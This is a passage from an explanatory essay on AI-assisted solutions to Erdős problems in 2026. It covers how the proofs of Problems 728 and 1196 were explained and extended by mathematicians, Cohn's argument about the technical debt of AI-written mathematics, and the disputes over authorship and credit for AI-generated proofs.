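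The paper adds information that readers would struggle to get from the Lean file. It explains the plan of the proof and matches each lemma to its part of the Lean file, so that readers can compare them. It also relates the proof to earlier research. Several mathematicians had looked for numbers that cause few carries when doubled, whereas this proof needs numbers that cause many.

The version of 27 January proves more than the Lean proof does. Tao had noticed that the argument could give a stronger result, and Pomerance had since written his note with explicit constants. Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to match those constants, which required one new idea.

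The original proof counted only the carries that a large digit causes by itself. In base 3, the only such digit is 2, so this gives about one carry for every three digits. But a 1 also causes a carry if one comes in from the right, because 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Counting those too gives about one carry for every two digits. In another conversation, Sothanaphan and ChatGPT showed that one of Pomerance's two constants is the best possible. They could give only a rough argument that the other is too.

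So the write-up improved the mathematics as well as the explanation.

### Why Tao cared about the rewriting

Tao wrote in January that he found the new ability to "rapidly write and rewrite expositions of the solution" more interesting than the solution itself.

Writing even one readable paper usually takes mathematicians a long time. They may rewrite the proof of a lemma if a referee asks for changes, but they avoid reorganizing the whole paper because that takes a lot of work and can introduce new errors. Reorganizing is much easier if a model does the rewriting and Lean can check the argument. Somebody who had no part in finding the proof can then produce a short version for specialists and a longer one for students. Tao imagined one official paper, held to the highest standards, alongside many looser AI-written versions. He still preferred people to write the most essential parts of the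 official paper.

Informal accounts of the results need checking too. In May, a visitor to Bloom's website had ChatGPT draw a poster about the solution of Problem 1196. Another visitor, with help from GPT-5.5 Thinking, found four major errors in it, according to the comments on Bloom's page for the problem. The first visitor posted a new version, and somebody found a mistake in that as well.

### Primitive sets and Problem 1196

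With Problem 1196, the AI's proof was badly written but contained an idea that specialists had missed.

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {5, 10, 15} isn't, because 5 divides 10. The prime numbers form a primitive set, as do the numbers with exactly two prime factors (4, 6, 9, 10, 14 and so on) and the numbers with exactly three.

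Many primitive sets are infinite, so counting their members doesn't help much in comparing them. Erdős instead gave each number n the score 1/(n log n) and added up the scores. The total for {6, 10, 15} is about 0.16, and the total for all the primes is about 1.64. Erdős proved that the totals have an upper limit, and conjectured that no primitive set has a higher total than the primes. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved the conjecture in 2022 as part of his doctoral thesis.

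Problem 1196 is about primitive sets that contain only large numbers. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in such a set is at least x, the total is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The 1 can't be replaced by anything smaller, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors are all at least 2^k, and their total approaches 1 as k grows.

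Lichtman had shown that the limit is at most about 1.399, but he couldn't lower that bound to 1. On 13 April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro lowered it to 1 in about 80 minutes, after a single prompt from Price.

### The model's first move

The proof uses chains of numbers in which each number divides the next, such as 1, 3, 6, 12. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain.

Suppose you build a chain at random, starting from 1 and multiplying by something at each step. Each number in a primitive set has some chance of being in the chain. These chances can't add up to more than 1, because the chain can't include two numbers from the set. If the chance of including n is close to 1/(n log n) whenever n is large, then the total score of a primitive set of large numbers can't be much more than 1, which is the conjecture. The problem is therefore to find a random chain that includes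 large numbers with about those chances.

The chains are easier to describe in reverse, from large numbers down to 1. In hindsight, earlier mathematicians had been using a chain in which you always divide by the largest prime factor. From 12, you go to 4, then 2, then 1. But the chances for this chain don't match Erdős's scores very well, and in its simplest form the argument gives a limit of about 1.78 instead of 1. Lichtman needed further ideas to lower this to 1.399.

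GPT-5.4 Pro's chain chooses the divisor at random and favours large primes without insisting on them. From 12, the possible steps are:

- divide by 3, with a chance of log 3/log 12, or 44 percent
- divide by 2, with a chance of log 2/log 12, or 28 percent
- divide by 4, also with a chance of log 2/log 12, or 28 percent

The chances add up to 100 percent because log 12 = log 3 + log 2 + log 2. The same rule works for every number n. You may divide n by any of its prime factors p, or by any higher power of p that divides n, and each has a chance of log p/log n. This rule uses the von Mangoldt function. Scientific American describes the formula as well known in related parts of mathematics, though nobody had thought to use it on this type of question.

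This chain includes a large number n with probability almost exactly 1/(n log n). One commenter on Bloom's website explained that the chance of a step from a multiple of n down to n depends on what you divide by and on the size of n, but not on which primes divide n. The chance of including n can therefore depend almost entirely on its size, as Erdős's score does.

### What people had to work out

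Lichtman told Scientific American that ChatGPT's raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to understand the argument. One of the commenters said that AI proofs, including this one, tend to cover routine steps at length without highlighting what is original.

The public summary of the model's reasoning didn't help much. It shows the model trying random chains early on, dropping them halfway through to look for counterexamples, then returning to them. The von Mangoldt function never appears in the summary, so readers can't tell where the most important idea came from or why the model kept it.

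Over the next three weeks, people supplied much of the missing explanation. They began with what "wrong turn" earlier mathematicians had taken. One commenter suggested that those mathematicians had moved too soon from whole numbers to continuous quantities. Another objected that neither Erdős nor Lichtman had done so. The first commenter then proposed a better explanation, which was that the older arguments relied mainly on a number's size and largest prime factor, while the new one tracks all the prime factors.

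Lichtman's 2022 proof had also used the second-largest prime factor. He had long hoped to extend it to the three largest prime factors, the four largest, and so on, but this led to complicated problems about integrals. The new chain avoided these problems.

People also tried chains similar to the one that worked. The model's chain can divide by 4 in one step, so it can go from 12 straight to 3 and skip the numbers with exactly two prime factors. A chain that removes one prime at a time never skips them. Barreto worked out a neat formula for the probabilities in such a chain, but these were too small for numbers with repeated prime factors, so the new chain couldn't immediately replace the old one, which made the model's choice look lucky.

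The ten further runs by Arb Research suggested that luck had mattered less than this. Almost all used random chains, although none highlighted the von Mangoldt version. Once you thought of using a random chain, several routes led to the solution. Two runs built their chains from random alarm clocks, one for each possible prime factor, and people later developed this into a general method for studying how large numbers are built from primes.

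### What the paper added

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) present a shorter proof of Problem 1196 in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* and apply the method to five other results.

| Result | Before April 2026 | AI's part in the new proof |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1196: the limit for large numbers is 1 | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proof by itself |
| Problem 1217: large enough sets contain long chains of numbers, each dividing the next | Open | A similar run found the first proof |
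| Problem 164: the primes have the highest total | Proved by Lichtman | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted, but people supplied the chain and suggested two key lemmas |
| A revised conjecture by Banks and Martin about numbers with only odd prime factors | Open | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |
| A primitive set of even numbers can't have a higher total than {2} | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
| An inequality by Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy | Proved in 2004 | No specific contribution listed |

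The table shows that the work is hard to divide neatly into a solution by AI and a generalization by people, because models contributed to most of the new results. One model found the first proof for Problem 1217 without help. Models also suggested five of the remarks in the paper, though the authors discarded several other suggestions. The authors say they wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves.

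One improvement made the proof's probabilities balance exactly. In the original proof they balanced only approximately, which required extra bookkeeping. Tao conjectured that an exact balance was possible, and George Lowther proved it. Barreto and the mathematician Will Sawin then independently found the formula. But several of Arb Research's runs had produced it too, so GPT-5.4 Pro could have supplied this part of the "human" contribution as well.

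The models don't seem to have explained how everything fits together. People recognized that earlier mathematicians had been using a random chain without calling it one, and that the new chain avoided the losses in their arguments. Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky carried the results over to polynomials and permutations. The paper also identifies a related question, Problem 143, where the method doesn't seem to work because the numbers needn't be whole and don't form the same kind of chains.

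Lichtman had suspected since graduate school that the questions about primitive sets were related, and he told Scientific American that the new method confirmed this. Tao was more cautious, saying in April that it was too early to judge the long-term significance.

The written version was also useful to AI agents. In June, *LeanMarathon* reported that a team of them had formalized the paper's results on Problems 1196, 164 and 1217, using its source text and a separate file of the statements to prove. The proof for Problem 1196 took 3,988 lines of Lean, and the other two took 14,592 between them. Aristotle had failed on the same paper after tens of hours.

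### The helicopter and the hike

According to the AI contributions wiki, AI solutions often lack the context that comes with a good human solution. A mathematician who solves a problem normally explains where the problem came from, how the solution relates to earlier work and how else the method might be used. They may also have learned a lot from failed approaches.

Tao compared solving a problem with AI to taking a helicopter to a place instead of hiking there. Hikers learn about the land on the way and can mark a trail for others. A proof that comes without that kind of understanding settles the question but may not make mathematicians any better at answering the next one.

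People can still explore the surrounding mathematics after an AI has solved a problem, as they did with Problem 1196. They found out why the chain worked, tried similar approaches, and connected the result to several other conjectures. They may have learned more than they would have from a slower human solution, since ten more runs of the model gave them other proofs to compare.

In a post on What's new (2026) about the paper, Tao divided the work into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. He wrote that AI had made the first two extremely fast, but that digestion was still slow and needed human experts' attention. Even so, a first version of the paper was ready three weeks after Price's prompt. The authors released it early because of public interest in the problem.

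But Problem 1196 was an unusually good candidate for this treatment. It was one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets, Lichtman had already spent years on the subject, and the idea turned out to be useful elsewhere. Few of the problems that AI solved in early 2026 had any of these advantages. Most of them may offer little worth exploring, and if so, the missing context matters less. Nobody can be sure without looking, though. Price didn't know that his answer was important, and it might have gone unnoticed if Barreto hadn't seen that it was special.

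### Cohn's argument about technical debt

Programmers call the work that quick, messy code leaves for later "technical debt." Henry Cohn (2026) applies the idea to proofs in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog.

Cohn argues that the purpose of academic mathematics is understanding, and that answers alone are worth much less. His reasons are practical as well as philosophical. People who lack understanding often don't know which question would help them most, so a machine that answers exactly what they ask may not give them what they need. Understanding also lets people apply a result in new situations.

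Cohn's example of a good solution is Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in eight dimensions, for which she won the Fields Medal. He had tried to solve the problem for many years. He would have liked to be first, but her solution taught him a great deal and gave him new problems to work on, so he considers himself better off. He wouldn't have gained this from hearing only that the answer was known.

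Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture is at the other extreme. The conjecture concerns the prime factors of numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid. Even then, it hasn't had the impact one would hope for, because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully. A Lean proof could remove doubts about whether it is correct, but it wouldn't make Mochizuki's ideas easier to use.

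Cohn thinks AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining their solutions. They often produce what he calls "math slop", which may be correct and even contain important new ideas, but is full of needless complications and very unpleasant to read. He says human work often goes through a similar stage, but mathematicians try hard not to leave it in that state.

Problem 728 gives some reason to think that the models will learn to write better. ChatGPT wrote much of a readable paper from a Lean file, though a careful person rewrote and checked it. But better writing would meet only part of Cohn's objection. He argues that nobody can gain a deep understanding by passively reading, however good the text or the teacher, and that people have to question the ideas and reconstruct them. The discussion of Problem 1196 looked much like this, with experts proposing explanations, correcting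 one another and trying variations that failed.

If Cohn is right, the main limit is the number of people willing to do this work. OpenAI's October 2026 collection contained 372 families of results. If each had needed eight authors for three weeks, as Problem 1196 did, they would have occupied nearly 3,000 mathematicians for that time. Many of the results probably deserve much less attention, and van Doorn has shown that one enthusiast can simplify and generalize many AI proofs. But the companies can produce another collection much faster than people can work through the last one.

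Mathematicians also have little incentive to try. Cohn points out that they get less credit for polishing somebody else's discovery, even if they understand it better than the person who made it. He expects this to change, perhaps quickly. In the paper on Problem 1196, the polishing led to new theorems, which mathematicians already reward. But somebody who spends a month making sense of a correct but messy proof may end up with only a clearer version of it.

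## Who got the credit?

Mathematicians usually list a paper's authors alphabetically, and all of them share the credit. The custom hides who did what, but readers could assume that the authors had found the proof themselves. With the Erdős problems, one person might prompt a model, run a second system to get a Lean proof, and leave the writing to somebody else. Websites, papers, companies and news outlets credited different names from that group.

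### One solution, several credit lines

The wording varied a good deal even for Problem 728:

- The Erdős problems community recorded it under "Barreto / ChatGPT / Aristotle".
- In the abstract of *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan credits an AI system "operated by Kevin Barreto".
- In the acknowledgements, he writes that "Kevin Barreto produced the original proofs".
- The Decoder used the subheading "GPT-5.2 Pro cracks an Erdos problem on its own".
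- Quanta Magazine reported that Barreto and Price had "used GPT-5.2 Pro to find a solution".

Sothanaphan describes the same work as both operating a system and producing a proof, though these sound like very different contributions. Price appears only in Quanta's version. Sothanaphan thanks eight participants in the discussion thread, three of them by username, and Price may not have posted there.

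Credit for the Lean files is just as inconsistent. Sothanaphan cites the file for Problem 728 under the name of Alexeev, who ran Aristotle, the system that wrote it. In the paper on Problem 1196, Alexeev and colleagues cite two AI-generated Lean proofs, one under Alexeev's name and the other under the name of a company, Math Inc.

The Decoder credited the solution of Problem 281 in three different ways in one news item. In the headline, GPT-5.2 Pro "solves another Erdős problem". In the first sentence, it "has helped solve" one, and in the second, Neel Somani "used the AI model to crack" it.

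The most complete short credit line appeared early, in the November 2025 report by Bubeck and colleagues. Sawhney and Sellke wrote there that Problem 848 had been solved "by the first author and GPT-5, in combination with online comments" from van Doorn, Weisenberg and Cambie. This credits the prompter, the model and the people whose ideas went into the prompt.

Company announcements put the AI first. Google DeepMind's team wrote in May 2026 that "our most capable agent autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems". Headline writers preferred a human story when there was one. Scientific American's headline about Problem 1196 was "An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI".

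### Four papers side by side

Papers can give a longer account of who did what. *Irrationality of rapidly converging series* (Barreto, Kang and colleagues, 2026) generalizes Aletheia's solution of Problem 1051 and explains each contributor's role before stating any mathematics. The table compares this paper with those on Problems 728 and 1196 and with OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem. The descriptions of OpenAI's paper come from the companion paper by Alon and colleagues.

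| Paper | Byline | Credit to the AI | Work credited to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 728, January 2026 | Nat Sothanaphan | "fully resolved autonomously by an AI system" | Barreto operated the system; Sothanaphan rewrote and checked ChatGPT's drafts |
| Problem 1051 follow-up, January 2026 | Five people, including Barreto | "autonomously solved by the AI agent Aletheia" | Several of the generalizations and all of the writing |
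| Problem 1196, May 2026 | Eight people, including Price and Barreto | "generated by an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro" | The final proofs, with AI proofs as starting points |
| Unit distance problem, May 2026 | OpenAI | "generated in one shot by an internal model at OpenAI" | Improving the explanation with Codex, an OpenAI tool |

Sothanaphan is the only author on the first paper, although he neither prompted the model nor found the proof. He makes this clear in the title by calling the paper "a writeup of Aristotle's Lean proof". A reader who saw only the citation "Sothanaphan (2026)" could easily think he had found the proof himself.

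Barreto and colleagues divide the credit most carefully. Erdős and Graham had asked about sequences that grow at least as fast as c^(2^n). The new paper shows that the 2 is more than you need. The golden ratio φ, about 1.618, is enough, as long as the sequence outgrows C^(φ^n) for every number C. The authors describe how they got there:

1. Aletheia answered the original question. It used rough estimates such as 1.7 < 2, which told the authors that there was room for improvement.
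2. The authors replaced 2 by the golden ratio, and extended the result to sums whose denominators multiply more than two neighbouring terms.
3. Gemini Deep Think picked out a further generalization from many plausible ones and proved it jointly with Aletheia.
4. The authors found counterexamples that show the growth condition can't be relaxed further.
5. They then weakened the other assumptions, using ideas from an earlier paper by Erdős.

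The sequence 2, 3, 5, 13, 61, 781, … illustrates the fourth step. From 5 onwards, each number is 1 more than twice the product of all the earlier numbers except the one just before it. The sequence grows roughly like C^(φ^n) for one particular C, and 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 5) + 1/(5 × 13) + … is exactly 1/4, which is rational.

A list like this is more informative than a byline, but it can still favour one side. Barreto and colleagues also write that Aletheia "autonomously" picked out the problems it could solve, which leaves out the graders' work. Most of the answers Aletheia accepted were wrong, and people had to find the good ones.

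The paper about Problem 1196 lists its authors alphabetically, so Price comes right after Lichtman, who had worked on primitive sets for years. Another author, Alexeev, gives his affiliation as OpenAI, the company that made the model. Sawin and Lowther contributed to the mathematics in the online discussion, but they appear in the footnotes rather than in the author list.

OpenAI's byline also leaves people unnamed. In the companion paper, Litt says that Sellke and Sawhney, both at OpenAI by then, asked him to check the proof, and Bloom writes that OpenAI researchers helped improve it significantly. Six months earlier, the credit line for Problem 848 had named even the people who left comments.

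### Credit for the prompter

There are at least four views about who deserves the credit for such a proof, and a hard case helps to compare them. Suppose somebody with no mathematical training gives a model an open problem and gets a proof. Lean confirms it and nobody can find an earlier one, but that person can't follow the proof. Price's situation is similar.

One view is that the prompter deserves the credit. Hardly anyone argues for this outright, but saying that "an amateur just solved" a problem, or that Somani used a model to solve one, naturally suggests it. The best argument for it is that attention is scarce. Litt points out that the most successful autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems, which gives those problems much more attention. Somebody has to decide to try, and before Price nobody had got a proof of Problem 1196.

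In the hard case, the prompter deserves credit for finding the proof, much as a walker deserves credit for coming across a fossil. But we don't normally credit the walker with the scientific description of the species. The prompter also deserves less credit if almost anyone could have done the same, and further runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on Problem 1196 suggest that many people could have.

### Credit for those who understand the proof

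Another view is that authors earn credit by understanding a proof and taking responsibility for it. Alexeev and colleagues take roughly this position. They acknowledge the "autonomous run" but add that the final proofs were "generated and reviewed by the human authors".

*New Directions in Irrationality* (2026) is even clearer about who did what. It says that the authors found the main approximation method and proved the first theorem without AI-generated arguments. AI then helped with the most technical parts of later proofs, including an estimate needed for the second theorem. The authors reconstructed, verified and wrote out these arguments themselves, and they "take full responsibility for all mathematical arguments, computations, and citations".

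This view is awkward when nobody understands a model's proof. Nobody would deserve credit for the proof until somebody understood it, even though the problem had been solved. The person who eventually explained it might then get credit for an idea that came from the model. In the meantime, a Lean check can show that the proof is correct, but not why the argument works or where else it might apply.

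The paper on Problem 1196 avoids this problem by listing both people who found the proof and people who understood it as authors. Together, the eight authors can answer for the paper. It is less clear that each of them can answer for all of it, but the same is true of many large collaborations that don't use AI.

### Credit for the AI or its maker

Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine, "A lot of my recent papers should be mostly credited to AI." He could reasonably claim a large share of the credit because he simplified and generalized the models' proofs, but he gives more weight to who had the ideas.

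Kovač put this view into practice in *On the Erdős problem #251*, whose byline is "ChatGPT 5.4 Pro (orchestrated by Vjeko Kovač)". The short note disproves a claim that certain sums involving the prime numbers must be irrational, by constructing one that equals 1. Kovač also co-wrote the Problem 1051 follow-up, whose byline lists five people and no AI.

Two of the mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof also credit the AI. Bloom writes that "the AI has solved a $500 Erdős problem". Arul Shankar of the University of Toronto thinks the proof shows that models can have original ideas and carry them through.

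This handles the hard case best, at least for deciding where the proof came from, because the model found the proof whether or not the prompter understands it. But a model can't correct the paper later or reply to someone who has found a gap.

A company can do those things, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three faulty manuscripts in October. That is a reason to name the company, but not to credit it with everything its models prove. OpenAI's staff gave their internal model the unit distance problem and arranged for experts to check the answer. They had nothing to do with Price's decision to try Problem 1196, so any credit OpenAI deserves for that proof is for building the tool.

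### Credit for earlier mathematicians

Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard raised a different objection to the unit distance paper. She writes in the companion paper that OpenAI's paper doesn't properly reference closely related ideas in the earlier literature. Readers would assume that a human author who left out those references didn't know the work, but they can't assume that about a model, which Wood describes as "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work".

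Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, also reported that the result challenged the norms for crediting ideas.

Alon and colleagues trace several ideas in the AI proof to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument: if you sort many objects into few boxes, some box must contain several. Hendrik Lenstra had used infinite towers of number fields to build error-correcting codes. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already constructed towers with stronger properties than the proof needed, and the model used a weaker version of their argument.

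Victor Wang asks whether those three expected an AI to use their work for a headline result that might make a company money. He thinks the "implicit social contract" between mathematicians and AI companies needs more attention. Mathematicians put their papers online for anyone to read, but may not have meant "anyone" to include AI companies.

It is hard to say how much credit this leaves for the model. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be "Look for a counterexample". For a later hint, Sawin suggested trying number fields of increasing degree while keeping certain prime ideals small. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short, because much of what the proof needs was already in the literature.

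Wood believes the same experts could have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. But she adds that they had no particular reason to look. Tsimerman did look briefly for a counterexample but didn't find one. He had thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. So the model deserves substantial credit for choosing this approach and completing it, even though other people had developed much of what it used.

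When a prompter can't follow a proof, earlier mathematicians are the people most likely to lose credit, because the prompter can't tell whose ideas are in it. In the following cases, somebody understood the proof well enough to recognize where it came from. Sothanaphan compares the proof for Problem 728 with work by Erdős and Pomerance. Alexeev and colleagues describe some of their arguments as generalizations of a 1966 proof by David Lubell. Barreto and colleagues trace one lemma to Joseph Fourier's proof that e is irrational, and another to a trick that Erdős attributed to Émile Borel.

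### Rules on authorship and disclosure

Most published rules give credit to the people who take responsibility for the proof. In January 2023, arXiv, the website where mathematicians post papers before journals review them, asked authors to report significant use of text-generating AI and told them not to list such tools as authors. It also reminded them that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, whatever tools they used.

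The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises many academic journals, took a similar position the following month, arguing that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. Large publishers, including Springer Nature and Elsevier, adopted similar rules that year.

Under these rules, Kovač could not list ChatGPT as an author on arXiv, but his note is on his university's website. OpenAI's byline doesn't obviously break the rules, because a company isn't an AI tool, but readers can't tell from it which people take responsibility.

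The byline could also matter for the $500 prize, which the Combinatorics Foundation pays only after a reputable journal publishes the solution.

Mathematicians have begun to write their own principles. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) cites the non-binding *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which calls for transparency and for keeping existing norms of attribution and human responsibility.

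Jin and colleagues also measured how often authors disclose their use of AI. They used a model to read all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The share that disclosed some use of AI rose from 4.75 percent in March to 24.14 percent in August. In 1,225 papers, the authors said AI had helped construct proofs.

These figures probably understate the use of AI, because they leave out authors who don't mention it. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more open about using it. The team was still checking a sample of the model's answers by hand.

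Citations don't always follow the authorship rules. For example, Jin and colleagues cite the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture as "Alpöge and Claude Fable 5, 2026" and another result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, as "Claude, 2026".

Jiang and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that separates several questions a byline combines: who contributed what and where the ideas came from, whether the proof is correct, and whether the result is original. Correctness and originality each need their own evidence. The checklist would work well for the hard case, because the prompter could report the prompt, the model and the Lean check, and say that nobody had yet explained the proof or traced its ideas.

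### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The dispute grew in the autumn, when the results became more famous. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September started arguments about credit, and De Toffoli and Duede deny that the company fully solved the problem.

De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution needs both a logically correct proof and an argument that mathematicians can understand and use. A correct proof used to come with such an argument, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without grasping its main ideas, but AI makes it possible to have the first without the second. They accept that the Lean proof is an important contribution because it makes the result certain, but they aren't convinced that the accompanying manuscript provides the understanding.

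On this view, whoever makes an AI proof understandable has helped solve the problem and deserves more than thanks for tidying up. That would suit the people who wrote the paper on Problem 1196. But the view makes the date of a solution depend on how many people try to understand the proof and how quickly they succeed. It seems simpler to say that the AI has proved the theorem and that people still have to explain it.

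A month later, OpenAI released its collection of more than 700 manuscripts. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics rejects the company's claim that the release advances mathematics and calls it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". The statement doesn't mention Navier–Stokes. The association points out that OpenAI is defending lawsuits over alleged plagiarism and copyright infringement, and accuses it of ignoring an advisory group that had told AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

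The association also objects that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." That is a fair complaint about who sets the direction of research, but it has little to do with who proved what. It also applies poorly to the Erdős problems, because Erdős published them for anyone to solve and offered money for many of the solutions.

Finally, the association urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Doing so could make attribution worse. In May, nine mathematicians agreed to examine the unit distance proof after OpenAI told them about it. If they had refused, readers might still not know how much the proof owed to Ellenberg, Venkatesh, Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.
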